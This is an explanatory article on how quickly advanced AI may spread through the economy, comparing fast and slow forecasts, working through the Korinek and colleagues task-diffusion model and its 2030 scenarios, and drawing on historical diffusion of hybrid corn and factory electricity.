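# How fast advanced AI will spread through the economy, and which policies would speed its spread

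## What the fast and slow accounts claim

The economic diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is the spread of AI systems from the companies that build them into the ordinary work of firms, public bodies and households. Economists and AI developers disagree about how long this will take. Some expect advanced AI to multiply output within ten or fifteen years, while others expect a change of that size to take decades, even if the systems keep improving quickly. The answer matters to governments deciding what to fund. If adoption lags behind development, spending on training, data and better regulation may help a country more than spending on building the best models, though the reverse may be true if AI spreads quickly without that support.

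### Terms and stages

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in many industries, as electricity did. Transformative AI is a stronger notion, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar definition in 2016. Forecasters often quantify it, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They usually use a tenfold acceleration of growth, which would raise a rate of 2 percent a year to about 20 percent.

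This definition concerns effects, so a model could outdo every human expert and still not be transformative if few people used it. Some economists instead use "transformative" to describe the technology's capabilities. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a September 2025 conference at which they asked colleagues to work out the economic effects of a technology they were to assume already existed. It consisted of millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. From here on, "transformative" has the first meaning.

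*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes four stages between a better model and a richer economy: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In invention, researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text. In innovation, someone builds a product on the method. In adoption, a person or firm decides to start using the product. In diffusion, use spreads through the economy, both to more users and to more of each user's work. A reviewer of the essay for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gave an example from law: the next language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms widely take up the tool. A firm that buys licences has adopted the tool, but its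 lawyers may still do most of their research without it.

Each stage has its own measure. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan lists benchmarks for methods, "uplift studies" (comparisons of people working with and without a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage, in which organisations adapt. The measurements can differ widely. An early estimate on the same slides was that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

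Much apparent disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different stages. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists when it will show up in output or jobs. So, as Sarma and colleagues point out, an expert who expects human-level AI by 2030 and another who expects no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right. Sarma and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look outdated, and some of the 69-year gap reflects the wording of the questions, but the gap is still large for a single profession.

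### What AI can do in late 2026

The capability of AI systems is no longer the main point of dispute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In December 2025 it put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. In November 2026 it reported up to 27 hours for public models on newer and harder tasks, most of them in software (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), who are sceptical about fast growth, say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that the explosion of capabilities technologists predicted is already happening. They link to OpenAI's solution of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The remaining argument over capability is about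 open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and tasks where success is hard to define. In their own first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

### From growth rates to levels

Forecasts in this debate usually come as annual growth rates, and these are hard to judge by feel. If income grows at a rate g for T years, it ends up (1 + g)^T times as large. Turned round, multiplying income by N in T years takes a rate of

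g = N^(1/T) − 1.

Doubling income in 15 years takes annual growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or about 4.7 percent. A tenfold rise takes 10^(1/15) − 1, or about 16.6 percent. Moll and Imas recommend estimating first how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate from that. They would bet that most people who do this arrive at much lower rates than if they had started with the rate.

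| Annual growth | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the recent US rate) | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 51 | about 2,600 |

The table assumes that the new growth rate starts immediately. Any delay raises the rate needed later to meet a given forecast for 2041. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, income would have to grow 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double by year 15, and nearly 25 percent a year to rise tenfold.

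Published forecasts cover almost the whole of this range. Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected fourteen of them, with additions to annual growth that run from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The spread is odd in shape. Twelve of the fourteen lie below 3 points, the other two stand at 18 and 30, and there is nothing in between. (The figures are not strictly comparable. Some refer to total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, and others to output itself; the 18 is a total growth rate and not an addition.)

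The two high entries in Cunningham's list are also model outputs rather than predictions. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from a simulation in which AI can do all work within 20 years. The 30 percent comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, run on its default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Much of the gap between the entries therefore comes from different assumptions about how much work AI will take over.

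### The fast account

In the fast account, growth reaches 10 percent a year or more within about a decade. Its best-known proponents run AI companies or have worked at them. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* his earlier suggestion that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year "may be possible". Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Situational Awareness* that he expects a century's worth of research to fit into a few years of the 2030s. He thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

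These dates are recent, but the idea is older. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson examined whether growth in world output would exceed 30 percent a year by 2100.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei gave 90 percent odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and roughly even odds that it would take only one to three. He was less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought it might take another year or two, and could imagine it taking five, though he doubted it would. If the first step took three years and the second took five, the revenue would arrive around 2034.

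High AI revenue does not necessarily mean fast economic growth, however. In the same conversation, Patel put the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion a year, so a trillion dollars of AI revenue would equal about 2 percent of it. AI companies could become the largest businesses in history while national output grew at well under 10 percent. The faster growth in the fast account depends on AI taking over most kinds of labour, so that a shortage of workers no longer limits output.

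Amodei and Aschenbrenner both accept that adoption takes time. Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but writes that in some places this will take years and that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time". Aschenbrenner allows that regulation may require doctors and lawyers to be human, that society may resist robot factories, and that such barriers would lower measured growth. He firmly predicts an industrial explosion only in fields where people remove these barriers, which is a narrower claim than the headline figure. He leaves open how much of the economy those fields would make up, and total growth depends heavily on that share.

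Aschenbrenner also appeals to precedent, using the economist Robin Hanson's table of how long the world economy has taken to double. It took about 230,000 years under hunting, 860 under farming, 58 in the early age of science and commerce, and 15 under industry. A 15-year doubling is again growth of 4.7 percent a year, but in total output, which grows partly because the population does. The table shows that growth has sped up before, but it has happened so few times that the table gives little reason to expect the next speedup around 2030 in particular.

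### The slow account

Narayanan and Kapoor published the best-known version of the slow account in April 2025. They expect transformative economic and social effects "on the timescale of decades". They call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that invention, innovation and adoption each move at their own speed, and that better models do not remove the limits set by the human stages. They present this account as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

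They name no growth rate either. People on this side usually take their numbers from economists, above all Daron Acemoglu of MIT. Cunningham summarizes Acemoglu's 2024 estimate as a rise in total factor productivity of no more than 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put his estimate of the gain in American output at under 2 percent over the decade. These estimates cover only ten years, so somebody could accept every step of Acemoglu's reasoning and still expect an industrial revolution by 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is closer to that than to the idea that AI will never have much effect.

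Their restatement in November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, makes this plainer. Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which in turn does better research. They still hold, as they did in 2025, that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than progress in the models will. The theses that sum up their view give no dates, so the estimate of "decades" still comes from the earlier essay.

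Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI on two axes, how seriously a person takes its potential and how seriously that person takes the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies score high on potential and low on obstacles, and Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's harshest critics do too. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed score low on potential and high on obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues want to score high on both. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Defenders of the status quo would accept that delay, but Kapoor and colleagues ask how drug testing could become faster. In this version of the slow account, the delay depends partly on policy.

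### Capable AI soon, slower growth

Some people take a position between the two accounts, accepting most of the technologists' claims about the models but few of their claims about growth. Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, but they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, which would still roughly double income in fifteen years. They say double-digit growth is possible under standard growth theory but requires several conditions at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and buyers for all the extra output. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast.

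They have, however, bet money that American output per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a weaker test than it may seem, because they would still win it if growth reached 12 percent in 2032, which would bear out Amodei's view and contradict their own baseline.

A large survey suggests that economists as a group are more cautious still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports the views of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 percent. Even in the moderate case, AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days and runs laboratories with little supervision. Yet the economists' median forecast for growth was 2.5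 percent a year, not far above the usual medium-run baseline of 2.0 percent.

The survey closed before most of 2026's advances, so its probabilities for AI progress are out of date. Its conditional forecasts are less dated because they assume a given level of progress. The economists also forecast growth on the assumption that by 2030 AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots could do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. Their median growth forecast then rose to 3.5 percent. Under the same assumption, their 80 percent range for 2050 was 1.0 to 7.0 percent, which is entirely below Amodei's range.

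People within the AI industry also disagree about growth. Moll and Imas say that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders, and the most outspoken insiders do make them. But the survey included employees of AI companies as a separate group, and the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 percent, according to the working paper's abstract. The economists' written reasons for their forecasts included the long lags that followed electricity and the personal computer, shortages of power and chips, an ageing population, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a rich country.

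## How capability, use and gain combine into growth

A forecast of AI's effect on growth depends on at least three guesses: how much of the economy's work AI can help with, how often people will use it for that work, and how much each use will save. Forecasters often leave these guesses implicit, so it can be hard to tell what they disagree about. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives each guess its own number and calculates what the numbers imply for the American economy up to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. But the paper's main formula is essentially the one Daron Acemoglu used to reach his very low estimate, and anyone can put different numbers into it.

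### Tasks and instances

The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks. A task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is one performance of it, such as reviewing a particular contract. The distinction matters because AI spreads instance by instance, even within a firm that has already adopted it.

Three numbers describe how far AI has got:

- The affected mass, m, is the share of the economy's work tasks that AI affects, weighted by labour cost.
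- The diffusion share, d, is the share of those tasks' instances actually done with AI.
- The gain per use, a, is the fall in the unit cost of an instance done with AI, measured in logarithms.

A gain of 0.45, for example, means the cost falls to e^(−0.45), or 64 percent, of its old level, so the same money buys about 57 percent more of the work.

To get from these numbers to the whole economy, Korinek and colleagues use Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. If one activity becomes slightly cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the fall in its cost multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. This gives

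TFP gain ≈ labour share × m × d × a.

Their own example uses the values they assume for the start of 2030 in a middle scenario. Labour receives 60 percent of income. AI affects 30 percent of the work that this pays for, which is 18 percent of the economy. People use AI on 40 percent of the instances, so it touches about 7 percent of the economy. Multiplying by a gain of 0.45 on each instance gives

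0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

or about 3 percent. So AI can cut the cost of a task by more than a third and still raise TFP by only a few percent, because most of the economy's costs lie elsewhere.

The formula treats AI that does an instance alone (automation) the same as AI that helps a worker do it (augmentation), because only the fall in cost matters for TFP. The difference between automation and augmentation does affect GDP, wages and jobs.

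### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues set out a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario. Each gain in the table is relative to an economy without AI, which would grow at 2 percent a year.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected mass, m | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion share, d | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per use, a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
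| Share of all work instances done with AI, m × d | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| TFP gain, simple formula | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain, full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain, full model | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios, but the simple formula multiplies the inputs together, so the TFP gain is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario. Forecasts of AI's effect vary so much partly because moderate disagreements about each input can multiply into a large disagreement about the result.

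The growth rates in the last row cover most of the positions in the wider debate. The modest scenario's 2.4 percent is close to the median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists, and the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent is in the middle of Amodei's range. The substantial scenario's 5.4 percent is slightly above the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas call reasonable. However, they meant a rate that the economy could sustain for 10 to 15 years, and the scenario reaches 5.4 percent only in its final year, after growth has been speeding up.

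The starting values are based on data and a good deal of judgement. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put m at 0.14, based on the tasks for which people already use Anthropic's Claude at work, and d at 0.10, based mainly on a Census Bureau survey of firms. Their starting values for a, between 0.30 and 0.45, reflect field trials and the experience of leading firms. An analysis of conversations with Claude had suggested a gain of 1.6, which would make tasks about five times cheaper. Korinek and colleagues start from roughly a quarter of that figure, and even in their extreme scenario a rises only part of the way to 1.6 by 2030. The 2030 values are assumptions. For m, they cover the range of tasks that an earlier study rated as feasible for language models, and for d, they lie between the fast uptake of chatbots and the much slower spread of older technologies.

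### Why GDP rises more than TFP

In every scenario the gain in GDP is more than twice the gain in TFP, because TFP leaves out output that comes from having more capital, and in this model AI leads to much more capital. When AI automates an instance, the firm pays for computing equipment instead of a worker. This raises the demand for capital and the return its owners earn, and the higher return attracts more investment.

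In the modest scenario, the capital stock ends up 2.3 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns about 40 percent of income, so this adds 0.4 × 2.3, or about 0.9 percent, to GDP. The TFP gain of 0.7 percent brings the total to 1.6 percent. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 90 percent of the instances it touches, compared with half in the modest one, and the capital stock is 56 percent larger. The additional capital adds more to GDP than the rise in TFP does, though higher unemployment offsets some of the gain.

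The GDP forecasts depend on an assumption about how much capital is added by 2030. The main results assume that each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent, which is more than saving at historical rates would provide in five years. Korinek and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because automating cognitive work mostly takes computing equipment, which companies can finance on a world market and build in a year or two. Under this assumption, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 32 percent. It would rise by 21 percent if the supply of capital increased by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, and by 43 percent if the economy could add any amount of capital at an unchanged return. TFP is therefore usually the safer figure for comparing forecasts. GDP is also a weaker guide to living standards than it might seem, since people have to forgo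 some consumption to build the extra capital.

### Changing use alone

Korinek and colleagues raise all three inputs together from one scenario to the next. The following results come from changing only d in their simple formula, which the paper does not do.

In this calculation, middling AI in wide use can raise TFP about as much as far better AI that is used less. Suppose AI becomes as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people use it in only 20 percent of the instances where it could help. The TFP gain is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.80, or about 4.8 percent, a third of the gain at 60 percent use. If AI reaches only the substantial scenario's capability but people use it in 60 percent of instances, the gain is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.45, or about 4.9 percent.

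The formula gives use no more weight than capability, since doubling any input doubles the result, but the inputs differ in how far they could still rise. If d really is about 0.10 today, it could grow tenfold before reaching its limit of 1. The affected mass could grow about four and a half times, from 0.14 to 0.62, the model's limit for all cognitive work. The gain per use has no fixed limit, but its contribution shrinks as it grows, for reasons the simple formula leaves out. So d has a lot of room to rise, but the formula doesn't measure how much it would cost to raise it.

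Changing d alone also assumes that d moves independently of the other inputs, which is probably not quite true. Better models make fewer mistakes, and people use a tool more when they have to check it less, so progress in capability should raise d as well. But people probably start with the uses that save them most. If later uses save less, a rise in d will lower the average value of a, and the calculations above will overstate the benefit of wider use. The model can't be used to estimate the size of either effect, because Korinek and colleagues set the path of d themselves and no firm in the model decides whether to adopt AI.

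### From shares of use to dates

The model assumes that d follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped path that economists often use for the spread of a technology. Use grows slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again as it approaches everyone. The formula is

d = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date at which use reaches 50 percent and κ sets the speed. A convenient property of this curve is that the odds of use, d/(1 − d), grow at the constant rate κ. At 10 percent use the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90 percent they are 9 to 1. Going from one to the other multiplies the odds by 81, so it takes ln(81)/κ, or about 4.4/κ, years.

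Each scenario's value of κ follows from its starting point of 10 percent in mid-2026 and its assumed level in 2030. The values are 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74, which give about 19, 9 and 6 years. Korinek and colleagues intended their curves to run only to 2030, so the later dates below are extrapolations.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use reaches 50% of affected instances | around the start of 2036 | late 2030 | mid-2029 |
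| Use reaches 90% | mid-2045 | early 2035 | mid-2032 |
| AI takes part in half of all cognitive work | mid-2040 | late 2032 | early 2030 |

The bottom row combines d with the growth of m, which follows a similar curve.

Much of the dispute between the fast and slow accounts concerns the value of κ. Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" would fit the modest curve, while Amodei's timetable requires something like the extreme one. Slow diffusion only partly explains the small gains in the modest scenario, which also holds the gain per use, a, at 0.30 permanently. If its curves continue to mid-2045, AI takes part in about 45 percent of all work in the economy, but TFP is still only about 8 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy slowly must therefore also expect the gain per use to keep rising.

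The dates depend on the level of use in mid-2026, which is uncertain. If it was actually 5 percent, then with the same values of κ, use would reach 90 percent about three years later in the modest scenario and about one year later in the extreme one. A more serious problem is the assumption that use eventually reaches every instance. If the law or customers' preferences permanently reserved a third of affected instances for people working without AI, use would never reach 90 percent, whatever the value of κ. Data from the early part of an S-curve are usually a poor guide to where it will level off.

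### One formula, two forecasts

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used different inputs in the formula behind Acemoglu's 2024 estimate and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's online tool for trying out the formula, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows the inputs side by side.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
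| Share of exposed tasks where AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The largest difference is in exposure. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that assessed, task by task, whether a language model could greatly reduce the time needed. Aghion and Bunel prefer an estimate of about 60 percent for the United States, from a study based on the human abilities each job requires.

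Both sides estimate the share of tasks where AI would be profitable from the same study of computer vision, software that interprets images. The study found that at current costs American firms would profit from using the technology in only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu uses that figure. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes the cost of AI will stay constant for ten years, when the cost of computing has been falling by about 22 percent a year. At that rate, the study projects a profitable share of around 50 percent after a decade. The share would be about 80 percent if costs halved every year.

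To estimate cost savings, Acemoglu averages the gains from two experiments, 14 percent for customer service staff and 40 percent for professionals doing writing and analysis. Aghion and Bunel use the higher gains that the customer service staff reached after a few months, and add a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu left out the programming trial because its task was very narrow.

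Because the inputs multiply, their contributions to the tenfold gap can be compared using logarithms. Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap, profitability for a third, and cost savings for only about a sixth. So the disagreement is mostly about how widely AI will apply and how often using it will be profitable. Events since 2024 seem to favour Aghion and Bunel on both points, since the models can now do far more and the argument for holding costs constant was already weak. Even so, their result of 0.68 percentage points a year is far below explosive growth. With the highest value in the literature for every input, they reach 1.24 points.

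Aghion and Bunel's second input counts the tasks on which AI would be profitable, while Korinek and colleagues' d counts the instances on which people use it. The two are equal only if firms use AI wherever it would be profitable, and the slow account consists largely of reasons why firms take a long time to do so. Using profitability in place of use therefore assumes that firms can catch up within ten years.

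Some estimates omit this step. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) describes experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with language models of different ages. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. Projecting this over ten years gives an average productivity gain of 175 percent. Multiplying that by an exposed share of 19.9 percent and a labour share of 57 percent gives a gain of about 20 percent for the economy. But the calculation assumes that people use AI on every exposed task. It also uses a percentage gain where the formula needs a logarithm, which for a 175 percent gain is about 1.0. Correcting for that lowers the result to about 11 percent, and including Acemoglu's 23 percent for use lowers it to under 3 percent. The experiments may well be right about how fast the models improve, but the estimate for the economy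 depends more on the share of exposed tasks on which people use AI.

*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate by analyzing 65 American industries separately. It finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, with the largest gains in services that depend on specialist knowledge and the smallest where the work is mostly manual.

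Annual averages like these can hide rapid growth in later years. The MIT Stone Center spreads the TFP gain in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario over the six years from 2024 and gets 0.51 points a year, which is less than Aghion and Bunel's figure. Yet GDP in the same scenario is growing at 5.4 percent by the final year, partly because of the extra capital and partly because very little of the TFP gain arrives before mid-2026. The modest scenario ends with almost the same TFP gain as Acemoglu's forecast, but in six years rather than ten.

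### What the American public expects

Korinek and colleagues also gathered inputs from the public. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how much people would use AI at work, how much time AI would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs.

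The median answers for 2030 correspond to an m of 0.44, a d of 0.40 and an a of 0.44. Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately on the answers of the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median result was a GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ran from 3 to 19 percent. (The companion web page, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, gives the typical figure as 10 percent.)

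Members of the public disagree most about the gain per use, although Acemoglu's estimate of it is fairly close to Aghion and Bunel's. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task that suited it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

The value for m may be unreliable because it depends heavily on how the question is worded. Judging by the list of eight tasks, the median person in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be capable of 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same group gave a median answer of 27 percent. That would put m at about 0.17, below even the modest scenario. With the other medians unchanged, the simple formula would then give a TFP gain of less than 2 percent. People may underestimate how much of their own job AI could do, or they may know things about the job that a list of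 tasks leaves out.

### Where the model stops working

The simple formula becomes less accurate as the gains get larger. It assumes that each task keeps its original share of spending, but when AI makes some tasks much cheaper, a growing share of costs goes to the others. The full model allows for this by treating tasks as complements, which people need in combination and cannot easily swap for one another. Leaving aside a small contribution from faster research, its TFP formula reduces to

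TFP with AI / TFP without AI = 1 / [1 − 0.6 × m × d × (1 − e^(−a/2))]².

In the substantial scenario this hardly changes the result. But if a were 1.6, as the conversations with Claude suggested, and m and d were as in the extreme scenario, the simple formula would give a gain of 29 percent and the exact one 23 percent. If AI did those instances for nothing, so that a was infinite, the simple formula would give an infinite gain and the exact one 49 percent. The other 70 percent of the work would have become a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. The bottleneck is tighter when it is harder to substitute one task for another, and published estimates of how hard this is vary widely. If substitution were easy enough, the gain would have no ceiling, but Korinek and colleagues choose a value at which it is fairly hard.

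The exact formula also slightly shifts the results for the two combinations that changed only d. Extreme capability with 20 percent use gives 4.1 percent, and substantial capability with 60 percent use gives 4.5 percent.

The model also limits AI's effects to cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. This omission matters more as time passes. If AI did all cognitive work at no cost, TFP would be about 2.6 times as high under the exact formula, but physical work would then hold back any further growth.

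Research plays only a small role in the model. AI makes the economy richer, a richer economy spends more on research, and by 2030 this raises the stock of useful ideas by 0.6 percent in the extreme scenario. These ideas make workers more productive but never improve AI itself, so the model cannot produce the explosive growth that some economists derive from automated research. Anyone who expects recursive self-improvement has to account for it by choosing a higher value of a. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. According to Anthropic, more than one economist who read a draft also argued that it might be too small.

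In the model, a fall in spending cannot cause a recession. As Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points out, the model excludes the possibility that people who lose their jobs to AI spend less and so cause layoffs elsewhere. It also leaves out the boost to demand from building data centres. These two effects work in opposite directions, and either could outweigh AI's effect on productivity in a given year.

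Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none of them can yet be ruled out. Some of their reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. No one has shown that models of this kind can predict well. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has no model with validated parameters for predicting social change from technical capability. They add that it is hard even to predict how much AI's coding ability will raise programmers' productivity.

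More data should narrow the range. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities, use and gains are rising. GDP may not reveal much in that time, because the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027 and an unrelated shock could easily hide the early differences. Direct measurements of how often people use AI, and how much they save when they do, will probably be informative sooner.

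## Why earlier technologies took decades

The S-curve that Korinek and colleagues assume for AI comes from studies of earlier technologies. Economists have fitted S-curves to the spread of seeds, farm machines and industrial equipment, and the fit is often good. They have two standard explanations for the shape, which differ on what would make a technology spread faster.

### Two explanations for the S-curve

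One explanation is that people learn about a technology from those who already use it. Economists call this an epidemic model, because an infection spreads in much the same way. Let Y be the share of potential users who have adopted, K the ceiling that this share eventually reaches, and κ the speed of learning. The yearly rise in use is then

dY/dt = κ × Y × (1 − Y/K).

Solving this equation gives the logistic curve from the previous section, with a ceiling of K instead of 1. With κ = 0.5 and K = 1, when 2 percent of firms use the technology, the share rises by about 1 percentage point a year, because few firms have experience to pass on. At 50 percent, it rises by 12.5 points a year. At 98 percent, it rises by about 1 point a year, because few firms are left to persuade.

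The other explanation is that firms differ in how much they would gain, and each adopts once the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a machine would save most firms between $40,000 and $60,000 a year, a few firms far more and a few far less. If the machine's yearly cost falls steadily from $100,000, only the few firms with the most to gain buy it at first. Most firms buy as the cost falls from $60,000 to $40,000, and the rest wait until it is very cheap. This too produces an S-curve, even if every firm knew all about the machine from the start.

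*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, reviews both explanations and several variants, including models in which each new adopter leaves less profit for the next. The shape of the curve can't show which explanation is right, but the answer matters for policy. Demonstrations and advice could help if firms hold back because they lack information. But if firms hold back because the technology would not yet be profitable, they are right to wait, and will adopt it only once it becomes cheaper or better.

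### Hybrid corn

The classic evidence comes from American farming. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each state and in smaller crop districts. Each curve measured when use took off, how fast it grew and where it levelled off. He then tested whether profit could explain the differences between places.

The starting dates varied widely. Parts of Iowa reached 10 percent hybrid seed in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia took until after 1948. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), a shorter account of the study, Griliches warns against blaming southern farmers for the delay. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first where they expected the largest profits, mostly the places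 with the most corn.

Profit also helps explain how fast farmers switched. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more almost everywhere, but a 15 percent gain is worth 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels and only 3 on land that yields 20. Farmers switched faster where the gain in bushels was larger and where each farm grew more corn. The ceiling on use was also lower where hybrids were less profitable. By 1959 nearly all the acreage in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but use had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where the seed did not pay on poorer land. Griliches expected better hybrids to raise such ceilings. In the theoretical model in Roman and Bertolotti's *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), a technology's ceiling likewise rises as related technologies develop.

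All this favours the second explanation, but learning played a part too. Farmers doubted the seed, and almost none planted their whole acreage with it the first time. Griliches points out that farmers notice a large gain sooner, so higher profits also speed up learning. He could not fully separate the effect of profit from that of the farmers' circumstances, because farmers in areas where corn grew badly were usually poor.

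The country took longer to switch to hybrid seed than individual districts did, because the districts started at different times. More than 25 years after the seed first went on sale in quantity, its share in the South was still changing.

### Electricity in factories

Factory electrification is the standard example of a technology that arrived long before most of its benefits. "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, made the example famous and used it to explain why computers had apparently done so little for productivity. According to figures from David's article repeated in the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the light bulb dates from 1879, but at the turn of the century only 3 percent of homes used electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

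*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the switch to electric power from the reports of engineers and manufacturers. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

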